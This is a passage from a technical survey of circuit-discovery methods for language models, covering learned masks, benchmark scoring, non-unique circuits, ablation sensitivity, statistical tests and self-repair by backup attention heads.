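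Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million connections. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". They learned one mask for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with three worked examples.

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
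| Mask for instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Mask for examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| In both masks | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two masks share 653 connections, which is 62.7% of the smaller mask and over 1,700 times the overlap expected by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that one mechanism explains much of the behaviour with both kinds of prompt. Although each circuit's accuracy was similar to the full model's, it gave the same answer as the full model in only 90% to 91% of cases on its own kind of prompt. The run used 32 H100 processors, and the resulting circuits were still too large to interpret fully.

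### How MIB scores a circuit

Each method so far came with its own tests, which made comparisons difficult. *MIB* provides common tests. Its circuit track covers the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions in an easy and a hard version. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Twelve model-task pairs remain after excluding those in which the model can't do the task. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt. For the name task, a private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

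Methods submit circuits of several sizes. For each circuit, MIB replaces every component or connection outside it with its value on the counterfactual prompt. It then measures the model's margin $m$, which is the score (before conversion to a probability) of the correct answer minus that of the counterfactual's answer. Faithfulness is

$$f(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(C) - m(\varnothing)},$$

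where $m(\varnothing)$ is the margin with everything replaced. Suppose the intact model has a margin of 3 and the fully replaced one has a margin of −1. A circuit with a margin of 2 then has a faithfulness of 0.75, and a circuit with a margin of 7 has a faithfulness of 2.

MIB measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that lower performance.

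### Matryoshka Attribution step by step

A learned mask normally gives a circuit of one size, so covering ten sizes means training many masks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train one list of scores that ranks all $N$ components for every size at once. The scores start at zero, and each training step does the following:

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $N - 1$.
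2. Draw a prompt and its counterfactual from the dataset.
3. Find the number $c_k$ for which the gates $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to exactly $k$, where $s_i$ is the score of component $i$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Repeatedly halving an interval finds it quickly.
4. Run the model on the prompt, with each component's output set to $\alpha_i A_i + (1 - \alpha_i)\tilde{A}_i$. Here $A_i$ is what the component computes in this altered run and $\tilde{A}_i$ is its value on the counterfactual prompt.
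5. Compute the loss, which on MIB is the negative of the margin.
6. Backpropagate the loss to the scores and update them.

The third step is called a sigmoid top-k mask. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, it gives these gates:

| Budget | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Every gate's value increases with the budget, and the order of the gates never changes. After training, the circuit of size $k$ consists of the $k$ components with the highest scores, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

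The budget also makes a sparsity penalty unnecessary, so there is no penalty weight to tune. For most preserving masks, the loss alone would be lowest with every gate open. For example, in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learn to predict a large model's circuit from a smaller model's, and need an L1 penalty to stop their sigmoid mask from selecting the whole model. In Matryoshka Attribution, the gates must add up to $k$, so one gate can open further only if others close. A component therefore rises in the ranking only if keeping it helps more than keeping others.

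The gates never reach exactly 0 in training, so every component meant to be removed keeps some of its original value. This leakage led De Cao and colleagues to use Hard Concrete gates. Arora and colleagues evaluate the final ranking with gates of exactly 0 and 1, so leakage can't inflate the reported scores, though it could still distort the ranking. When they used hard gates in the forward pass during training, the average CPR on validation data fell from 2.06 to 1.96 for masks over components and rose from 6.59 to 6.88 for masks over connections, so leakage doesn't seem to matter much here.

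#### The first step is a gradient attribution

Before training, all the scores are equal, so every gate is $t = k/N$. Let $g_i(t)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to gate $i$ when all the gates are at $t$. It equals the difference between the component's own value and its counterfactual value, multiplied by the gradient of the loss at that component. The derivative with respect to the score is then

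$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = t(1-t)\big(g_i(t) - \bar{g}(t)\big),$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average over all components. The average appears because opening one gate closes the others. Since the budget is random, the expected first update averages this expression over $t$ from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\big(g_i(t) - \bar{g}(t)\big)\,dt.$$

Without the factor $t(1-t)$ and the subtracted average, the result would be integrated gradients along a path from the counterfactual values to the original ones. The first step of plain gradient descent therefore ranks components by a version of integrated gradients that weights the middle of the path most.

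In later steps the gates are no longer equal, so each component's gradient depends on which others the current ranking keeps. Learning from these gradients raised the average CPR for masks over components from 1.33 to 2.06. With learning switched off, the method scored about the same as a standard variant of integrated gradients (1.31).

The match also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular one, rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, so with its usual settings its first step depends almost only on the sign of each gradient. On individual neurons, Adam did worse than plain gradient descent until Arora and colleagues changed a setting to preserve the gradients' sizes.

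#### Results and cost

On MIB's private test set, Matryoshka Attribution over connections had an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up on the leaderboard. It beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

Arora and colleagues also compared Matryoshka Attribution with two older ways of learning masks over components. One uses Hard Concrete gates and an L0 target, as in Edge Pruning, and the other sigmoid gates and an L1 penalty. A single mask from either method is tuned to one size and does badly at others, so they trained up to nine masks per task with different penalties and used the best fit for each size. These sweeps took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution, because they needed several runs per task and each run took 3,000 steps instead of 500. They still scored 0.21 lower on average on the public test set.

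The masks in the sweeps were almost nested, even though nothing in their training required it. With sigmoid gates, a larger mask contained on average 97% of a smaller one, compared with 90% for Hard Concrete gates. This supports using a single ranking for all mask sizes.

### What the benchmark score rewards

Arora and colleagues criticise the CPR score, on which their own method leads. Their first objection is that the margin has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. Because MIB's circuit sizes run from almost 0 to 1, a score of 5.6 means that faithfulness averaged about 5.6, so the circuits restored on average more than five times the margin that the intact model has over the fully replaced one. They do this partly by leaving out components that suppress the correct answer.

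They also object that the score is dominated by large circuits. The sizes are spaced logarithmically, but the area is linear, so half of it lies between circuits with 50% and 100% of the model. Circuits with up to 1% of the model account for less than 1%. A random order has a faithfulness near 0 until half the model is in the circuit and then rises to 1, which gives an area of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times (0 + 1) = 0.25.$$

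Shao and colleagues found exactly this for their random baseline, which scored 0.25 on all six tasks.

To correct for both problems, Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness, which is how often the circuit ranks the correct answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, Matryoshka Attribution mostly loses its lead and is either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on the type of component. Drawing small budgets more often during training puts it ahead but worsens its CPR somewhat.

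*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method called JuntaLearner, evaluated Matryoshka Attribution less favourably using CMD, which penalises a margin that is too large as well as one that is too small. The paper summed $1 - \text{CMD}$ over the 12 combinations, so a perfect method would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and the released Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0. The paper attributes most of Matryoshka Attribution's advantage in CPR to overshooting the intact model.

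This doesn't mean that Matryoshka Attribution chooses irrelevant components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its faithfulness curve rose earlier than JuntaLearner's, meaning that it recovered the behaviour with fewer components. One would expect the overshoot from a loss that rewards a bigger margin without limit. Training the same ranking to match the intact model's output, as Edge Pruning does, should remove this incentive and make the circuits better evidence of how the model normally works.

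JuntaLearner learns a switching mask. At each step it draws a set of heads, sets them to their counterfactual values and favours sets that do the most damage, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with Matryoshka Attribution by learning masks over attention heads for 15 combinations of models and tasks. Matryoshka Attribution was better at preserving the behaviour in 8 of the 15. JuntaLearner was better at destroying it in 12, and in 13 it scored better at destroying it without harming other tasks. Each method did better more often on the objective it was trained for, so a ranking of heads for a task depends on whether the mask was trained to preserve the behaviour or remove it.

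### Masks for recalling a single fact

The two purposes can also be combined in one objective. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, used such masks to test whether a language model stores a fact in one place. A model may correctly recall that Paris is the capital of France when it answers an open question, fills in a blank, chooses from four options or judges whether a statement is true. If it uses one stored copy of the fact for all these formats, removing the fact for one format should also remove it for the others.

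They learned a separate mask over all the attention heads and feed-forward neurons for each combination of fact and format, using four loss terms:

- **Necessity.** Zeroing the chosen components should lower the probability of the correct answer to chance, which is 0 for open questions and 0.25 for four options.
- **Sufficiency.** The researchers replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless placeholders and restore the chosen components to their values on the original prompt. This should bring back the correct answer.
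- **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- **Sparsity.** An L1 penalty keeps the number of chosen components small.

They trained each mask on five wordings of the question and tested it on two others. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the chosen components lowered accuracy on the target combination of fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Restoring the components in the corrupted prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. Results were similar in three other models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

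The procedure was set up to find separate components, since the specificity term penalises any overlap in effect and each new mask for a fact excluded the components that earlier masks had chosen. Elhelo and colleagues report that the masks were almost disjoint even without this exclusion. Still, although the result shows that format-specific components exist, the model may also have shared components that the specificity term steered the masks away from. Two of the four models were from the Gemma family, in which average activations are often far from zero, so zeroing components in those models may do some damage unrelated to the fact.

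Elhelo and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on masks. They followed 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. If all formats shared a store, a fact that the model could recall in one format should have been available in every other format it had mastered, but this did not hold in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test.

Formats in which the model chooses or judges an answer were less separable than formats in which it produces one. Their masks did more damage elsewhere or less damage to their target. On a combined measure where 0 means perfectly separable, the formats in which the model chooses or judges an answer averaged 0.21, and those in which it produces one averaged 0.11.

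The masks also had different effects when the model reasoned in writing before it answered. For facts about which country a landmark is in, zeroing a format's own components in Gemma-2-9B lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Zeroing the components of whichever other format did the most damage lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. This suggests that the model uses components tied to several formats when it reasons in writing, so it may still be able to work out a fact that a mask removes from its direct answers.

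Elhelo and colleagues did not establish how many sets of components support the same fact in the same format. They suggest excluding the components that the first mask selected and searching for another necessary and sufficient set.

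## When several masks work equally well

Elhelo and colleagues suggest a second search, which would test whether a mask is unique. Many probably aren't. If either "great" or "superb" is enough for a classifier, a mask that keeps only "great" scores as well as one that keeps only "superb". Which mask is learned then depends on the starting values and random gate draws, and may change with the seed, so the mask doesn't show that the model relied more on the kept word.

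The number of equally good masks can grow quickly. Suppose a network has ten pairs of interchangeable attention heads and a task needs one head from each pair. Then $2^{10}$ = 1,024 different masks of ten heads work equally well. If two training runs each choose at random within every pair, their masks will share about five heads out of the 15 or so that appear in either. The Jaccard index, the usual measure of overlap between circuits, is then about 5/15 = 0.33. It can be low even when both masks are equally good.

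### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can list all the sufficient sets instead of optimising for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran the possible subnetworks with everything else removed and found 85 that matched the full network on all the validation data.

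They then tried to explain what the neurons in each circuit compute by matching each neuron's activations to a logic gate such as AND or OR. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 536 consistent interpretations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different logical formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps when values were swapped between inputs. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total.

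The 85 circuits are probably not 85 competing mechanisms, because adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit often produces another working circuit, and the count includes both. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity was not enough to identify one explanation, and they question why an explanation should be rejected just because it has one more neuron than a completely different one.

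Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network on more logic gates at once lowered the count, up to about four gates, which fits the idea that a network with more tasks has fewer unused components. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

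Any of the circuits can be used to predict the network's outputs on this task. But claiming that the network uses the neurons in one particular circuit requires a reason to prefer that circuit over the others.

### Two masks for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can push an optimiser away from the first one it finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, learned a mask over GPT-2's connections for the name task, then trained a second mask with an extra penalty

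$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the set that the first mask kept, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the learned weight for keeping connection $e$. They set removed connections to zero and counted an answer as correct if the model preferred the right name to the other name in the prompt.

| | First mask | Second mask |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 1,158 | 1,289 |
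| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with only these connections | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with all the other connections | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two masks share 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random masks of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is above chance but small. As Chen and colleagues collected more masks, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a mask with only three connections, and they could still find other good masks after removing any one of the three.

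Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation, unlike backup components, which take over only after an ablation. The last row of the table makes that conclusion doubtful. If the two masks were interchangeable, like "great" and "superb", accuracy should have stayed high when the first was removed. But it fell to about chance, although 1,193 of the second mask's 1,289 connections were still in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are crucial, or perhaps the second mask works only when the rest of the network is set to zero. The training objective also rewards masks whose removal breaks the task. The experiment shows that each mask is sufficient when everything else is set to zero, but not that the intact model uses both.

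Without a penalty on overlap, repeated searches may keep finding a common core of connections. Makou and colleagues ran the greedy search ACDC three times on each of five sets of copying prompts in five Pythia models, giving 75 circuits. The circuits differed even between runs on the same kind of prompt. But in every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared for most sets of prompts recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They therefore suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

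The evaluation method can hide differences between circuits. If the test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected outgoing connection, accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher than if it keeps only the selected connections. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Using the same procedure, they found that the circuits for the two rules differed in structure and function.

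Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another, including in the name task. Overlap can also mislead, because circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the ARC science questions, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better test of whether two circuits share a mechanism than comparing their parts.

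### Changing the data or the ablation

Some of the variation between circuits comes from noise, which more data could reduce. True ties would remain even with unlimited data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025) measured the variation without trying to separate the two causes. They studied gradient-based circuit discovery in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the name task, subject-verb agreement and a task about choosing a later year. For each model and task, they sampled the original examples with replacement to make 100 new datasets and repeated the whole search on each.

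The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections means about 72 in common. The index was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, which means more than about 89 connections in common out of 100.

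Settings that researchers often choose by habit had an even larger effect. On the year task, seven configurations of the method gave circuits of 10 to 33 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of these circuits were nearly tied on faithfulness, disagreeing with the full model on 19% to 20% of inputs. But their overlap with the median circuit, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.086 to 1.

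Méloux and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods, so their numbers don't transfer directly to learned masks, but part of the problem is more general. In GPT-2 Small, they also measured the exact effect of each connection on individual inputs, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Any method that averages such effects over a limited dataset and then keeps or drops each connection can produce different circuits because of small fluctuations.

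Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a different ablation can also change which circuit is correct. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different ablation procedure. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found the circuit for the name task by hand and reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2's margin between the two names. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some procedures gave scores below 0.

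They explained the cause with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of the model's connections carries only the characters' positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection can be removed, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection must be kept. Three search algorithms had seemed to fail on such models because they used resampling but were scored against reference circuits defined by zero ablation. When the reference circuits matched the algorithms' ablation method, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

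### What DiffMask's stability measures

De Cao and colleagues reported standard deviations over five seeds for DiffMask's scores of 0.05 for input tokens and 0.03 for hidden states, which look small compared with these results. They measure how much the scores change when the researchers retrain the mask predictor for the sentiment model, but not how much they would change with a resampled training set, a different margin or another BERT model fine-tuned on the same data.

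A small average standard deviation can also hide a tie between tokens. Suppose a 20-token review contains "great" and "superb", and the predictor keeps "great" in three runs and "superb" in the other two, while the other 18 tokens get the same scores every time. The standard deviation is 0.49 for each of those two words and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.049. If De Cao and colleagues averaged over tokens, their figure for inputs could reflect either one such swap in every sentence or small changes spread over all the tokens. The distribution of standard deviations across tokens would distinguish the two cases.

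Masks from a shared predictor are less likely to swap one word for an equally good one across seeds than masks fitted to single sentences, because the same classifier has to work for thousands of inputs. When either of two words would be enough, the classifier may keep both. The resulting mask would be stable across seeds and arguably describe the model better, but it wouldn't be the smallest sufficient set. A stable mask is therefore not necessarily the only one that works.

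### Removal in any combination

An ordinary mask has to preserve the output when all the supposedly unimportant parts are removed at once. Two parts that cancel each other can be removed together without changing the output. For example, if a model gives an answer a score of 5, with part A adding 3 and part B subtracting 3, removing both leaves the score at 5.

| Part A | Part B | Score |
|---|---|---|
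| Kept | Kept | 5 |
| Removed | Removed | 5 |
| Removed | Kept | 2 |
| Kept | Removed | 8 |
| Half strength | Removed | 6.5 |

A mask that removes both parts preserves the score and is smaller than one that keeps both, so optimisation favours it. Early in training, random gates sometimes remove one part without the other, which incurs a penalty. That penalty disappears once both gates are almost always closed.

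In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers at the company Goodfire set a stricter test. They give each part $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and set its strength to

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

The test requires the output to stay about the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$. A part with importance 1 always has full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength. If A and B both have importance $g$, the worst choice of $r_c$ keeps one at full strength and cuts the other to $g$, which changes the score by $3(1 - g)$. This change is small only when $g$ is close to 1, so the test counts both parts as important.

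The same rule would reduce the hindsight bias in the explanation of the digit-counting network, but not eliminate it. For the input 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1, exact erasure keeps a single 8. That 8 would fail, because removing only the other two 8s leaves one 8 and two 1s, which changes the answer. The smallest set that passes is all three 8s, which still leaves out the 1s that the network also counted.

The paper's main argument for the rule is that a weaker one would accept decompositions that have nothing to do with the model. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example, design it to reproduce the model's output on that example, and call it unimportant on all the others. Removing all the unimportant components at once would always give the right output, but the result would be a lookup table. Under the stricter rule, some components for other examples may stay in place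 and interfere, so the lookup table fails. The rule also lets explanations be combined. If one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, the model should still work on both inputs when the two sets are kept together.

#### Results on a small language model

The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. About 10,000 of these pieces were in use after training. A second network predicts each piece's importance at every token from the model's activations.

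On average, 205 pieces were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when the researchers varied the strengths.

| Strength of the pieces | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

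The last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss. Even the ordinary test, removing all the unimportant pieces together, made the model noticeably worse.

Removals chosen by gradient ascent to be harmful did much more damage, even though they removed only pieces marked as unimportant. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 with 20 steps of the search, 3.8 with 80 and 40.2 with 320. If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the token's probability after the removal was 0.44, and 40.2 would mean that it was practically zero.

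The researchers want more robustness, but they argue that complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 inactive parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a score, half in each direction. Together they add nothing, but removing only the negative ones raises the score by 5. Under a test that allowed such selective removal, all 1,000 would count as important. To avoid rewarding such fine-tuning, the evaluation uses the same removal strengths for all 128 sequences in a batch, so a harmful choice has to work on many inputs. The researchers don't settle how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging it by the removals people are likely to make in practice.

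The importance predictor is another reason for caution. Its eight transformer layers have about 400 million weights, around six times as many as the model it explains, and it receives activations from every layer of that model. Unlike DiffMask's classifiers, it has no safeguarding limits on size and depth, so the Goodfire method has to rely mostly on the removal test, which the current decomposition only partly passes.

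The standard is still much higher than for ordinary learned masks. According to the paper, ordinary masks are very unlikely to survive adversarial removals, but this is an inference from how researchers train them, not an experimental result.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Statistical tests can help to determine whether a circuit's score could be due to chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three:

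- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on an example.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should significantly change its performance.

The independence test can detect some of the redundancy that a preserving mask misses. A circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable heads can pass the equivalence test but should fail the independence test, because the other head still does the task after the circuit is removed. The minimality test needs a correction for the number of connections, because testing 1,000 useless connections at the 5% level would make about 50 look useful by chance.

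A result can also be statistically significant without being specific to a trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on a network with the same architecture and random weights, a check it calls a low bar. When the paper applied this check to probing classifiers, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the effects in standard analyses became much smaller.

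Confidence intervals are useful for comparing masks with similar scores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives the number of tests needed for an interval of $\pm\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

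At 95% confidence, an interval of ±0.05 requires 738 tests, and ±0.01 requires 18,445. These counts assume that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes the interval unreliable, so Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments.

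Under this method, the data from GPT-2 circuits for the name task did not support some apparent differences between circuit-discovery methods. The intervals apply only to the stated interventions. For example, swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 tests a milder claim than swapping with probability 0.5, and the same explanation may pass one test and fail the other.

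## When other parts compensate for a removal

Even a precise ablation score can understate what a component did in the intact model. When the component's output changes, the network recomputes everything downstream, and some later components may contribute more to the answer than before, restoring part of the lost behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

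Researchers first observed self-repair in the name task, where GPT-2 Small has to pick the right one of two names in a prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Replacing the outputs of all three with average values reduced the margin between the two names by only 5%.

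They then looked for heads that now influenced the output directly, and labelled eight of them backup name movers. Of two negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the right name, one now lowered it less and the other began to raise it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards robustness to missing parts.

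McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to a word's score. The output layer can compute this from that layer's output alone, because a transformer's final hidden state is the sum of its components' outputs. The total effect is measured by ablating the layer, and it includes any changes this causes in later components.

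On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also damages later parts that depend on the removed one. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

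Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where both changes concern the correct next word. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the output layer, the model divides the final hidden state by a scale $S$ that grows with the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution gets larger:

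$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough guide because the fractions are hard to measure.

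A second cause is that some later neurons partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. For one head in a small model, the neurons that compensated most varied by token, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

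The amount of repair varied just as widely. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They still think ablation can usually show which components belong in a circuit, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they seldom go unnoticed, even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline components.

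### Conditional Co-Ablation

If some heads matter only after others are removed, a search for them should remove the others first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and tested it on the name task. The last row of this table shows that zeroing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28. The other rows give each group's direct contribution to the margin.

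| | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin between the names | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Gong and colleagues credit the recovery to the eight backup heads, whose contribution roughly tripled. But by these figures, the backups supplied only about half of the recovery (1.11). The other heads supplied slightly more (1.16), because as a group they went from lowering the margin to raising it.

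Tests on the intact model can miss a backup entirely. If a head has no effect until the main heads fail, removing it from the intact model changes nothing, and its gradient can be zero. A head that does nothing at all gives the same results. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate head $u$ twice. They remove it from the intact model and record the change $\delta_u$ in the scores of all words. Then they remove the main set $S$, remove $u$ as well, and record the further change $\delta_{u \mid S}$. The head's rank depends on

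$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change in score across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every word's score gives $\mathcal{E} = 0$, as it should, because the probabilities don't change.

In an invented model with three heads, head A adds 3 to a margin, head B adds 0.5 while A is in place and 2.5 once A is gone, and head C always adds 1.5. C has a larger effect than B in the intact model. But with A as the main set, the effect of removing B grows from 0.5 to 2.5 while the effect of removing C stays at 1.5, so the method ranks B first.

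Conditional Co-Ablation ranks the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small using 283 passes over a set of 96 prompts and no gradients. It placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best standard attribution method, applied to the intact model, and 75.8% for $\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S})$ without the subtraction. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked the name movers' in the intact model reached 93% on the same measure, but removing the heads this ranked highest was a poorer match for removing the backups. Conditional Co-Ablation placed only four of the eight backups among its top eight heads.

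This test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups by their influence after the same removal. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads using only measurements of the intact model, and the method did at least as well on it (98.3%). When they removed sets of three other heads, which did similar damage, the ranking found the backups less often than chance would. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the removal does.

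To check that the selected heads compensate for the removal, they removed the name movers and held the method's top eight heads at their original outputs so that these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads and 0.27 for random heads.

The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In twelve further tests covering four kinds of head, the method's scores correlated with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

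Some behaviours may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for the concept of animacy from each of four models, then repeated the gradient-based search on the remaining connections and found almost nothing. The search may have missed a compact backup, because a similar gradient method ranked GPT-2's backups little better than chance in Gong and colleagues' comparison. The animacy paper also notes that a backup could be spread over many connections.

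### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating components respond to a component all the time, not just when it is removed, and that ablation only exposes this. On this view, the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a component that switches on when another fails.

Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. Each prompt was paired with one that differed only in the fact it asserted and had the opposite answer. In each model, a core of one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

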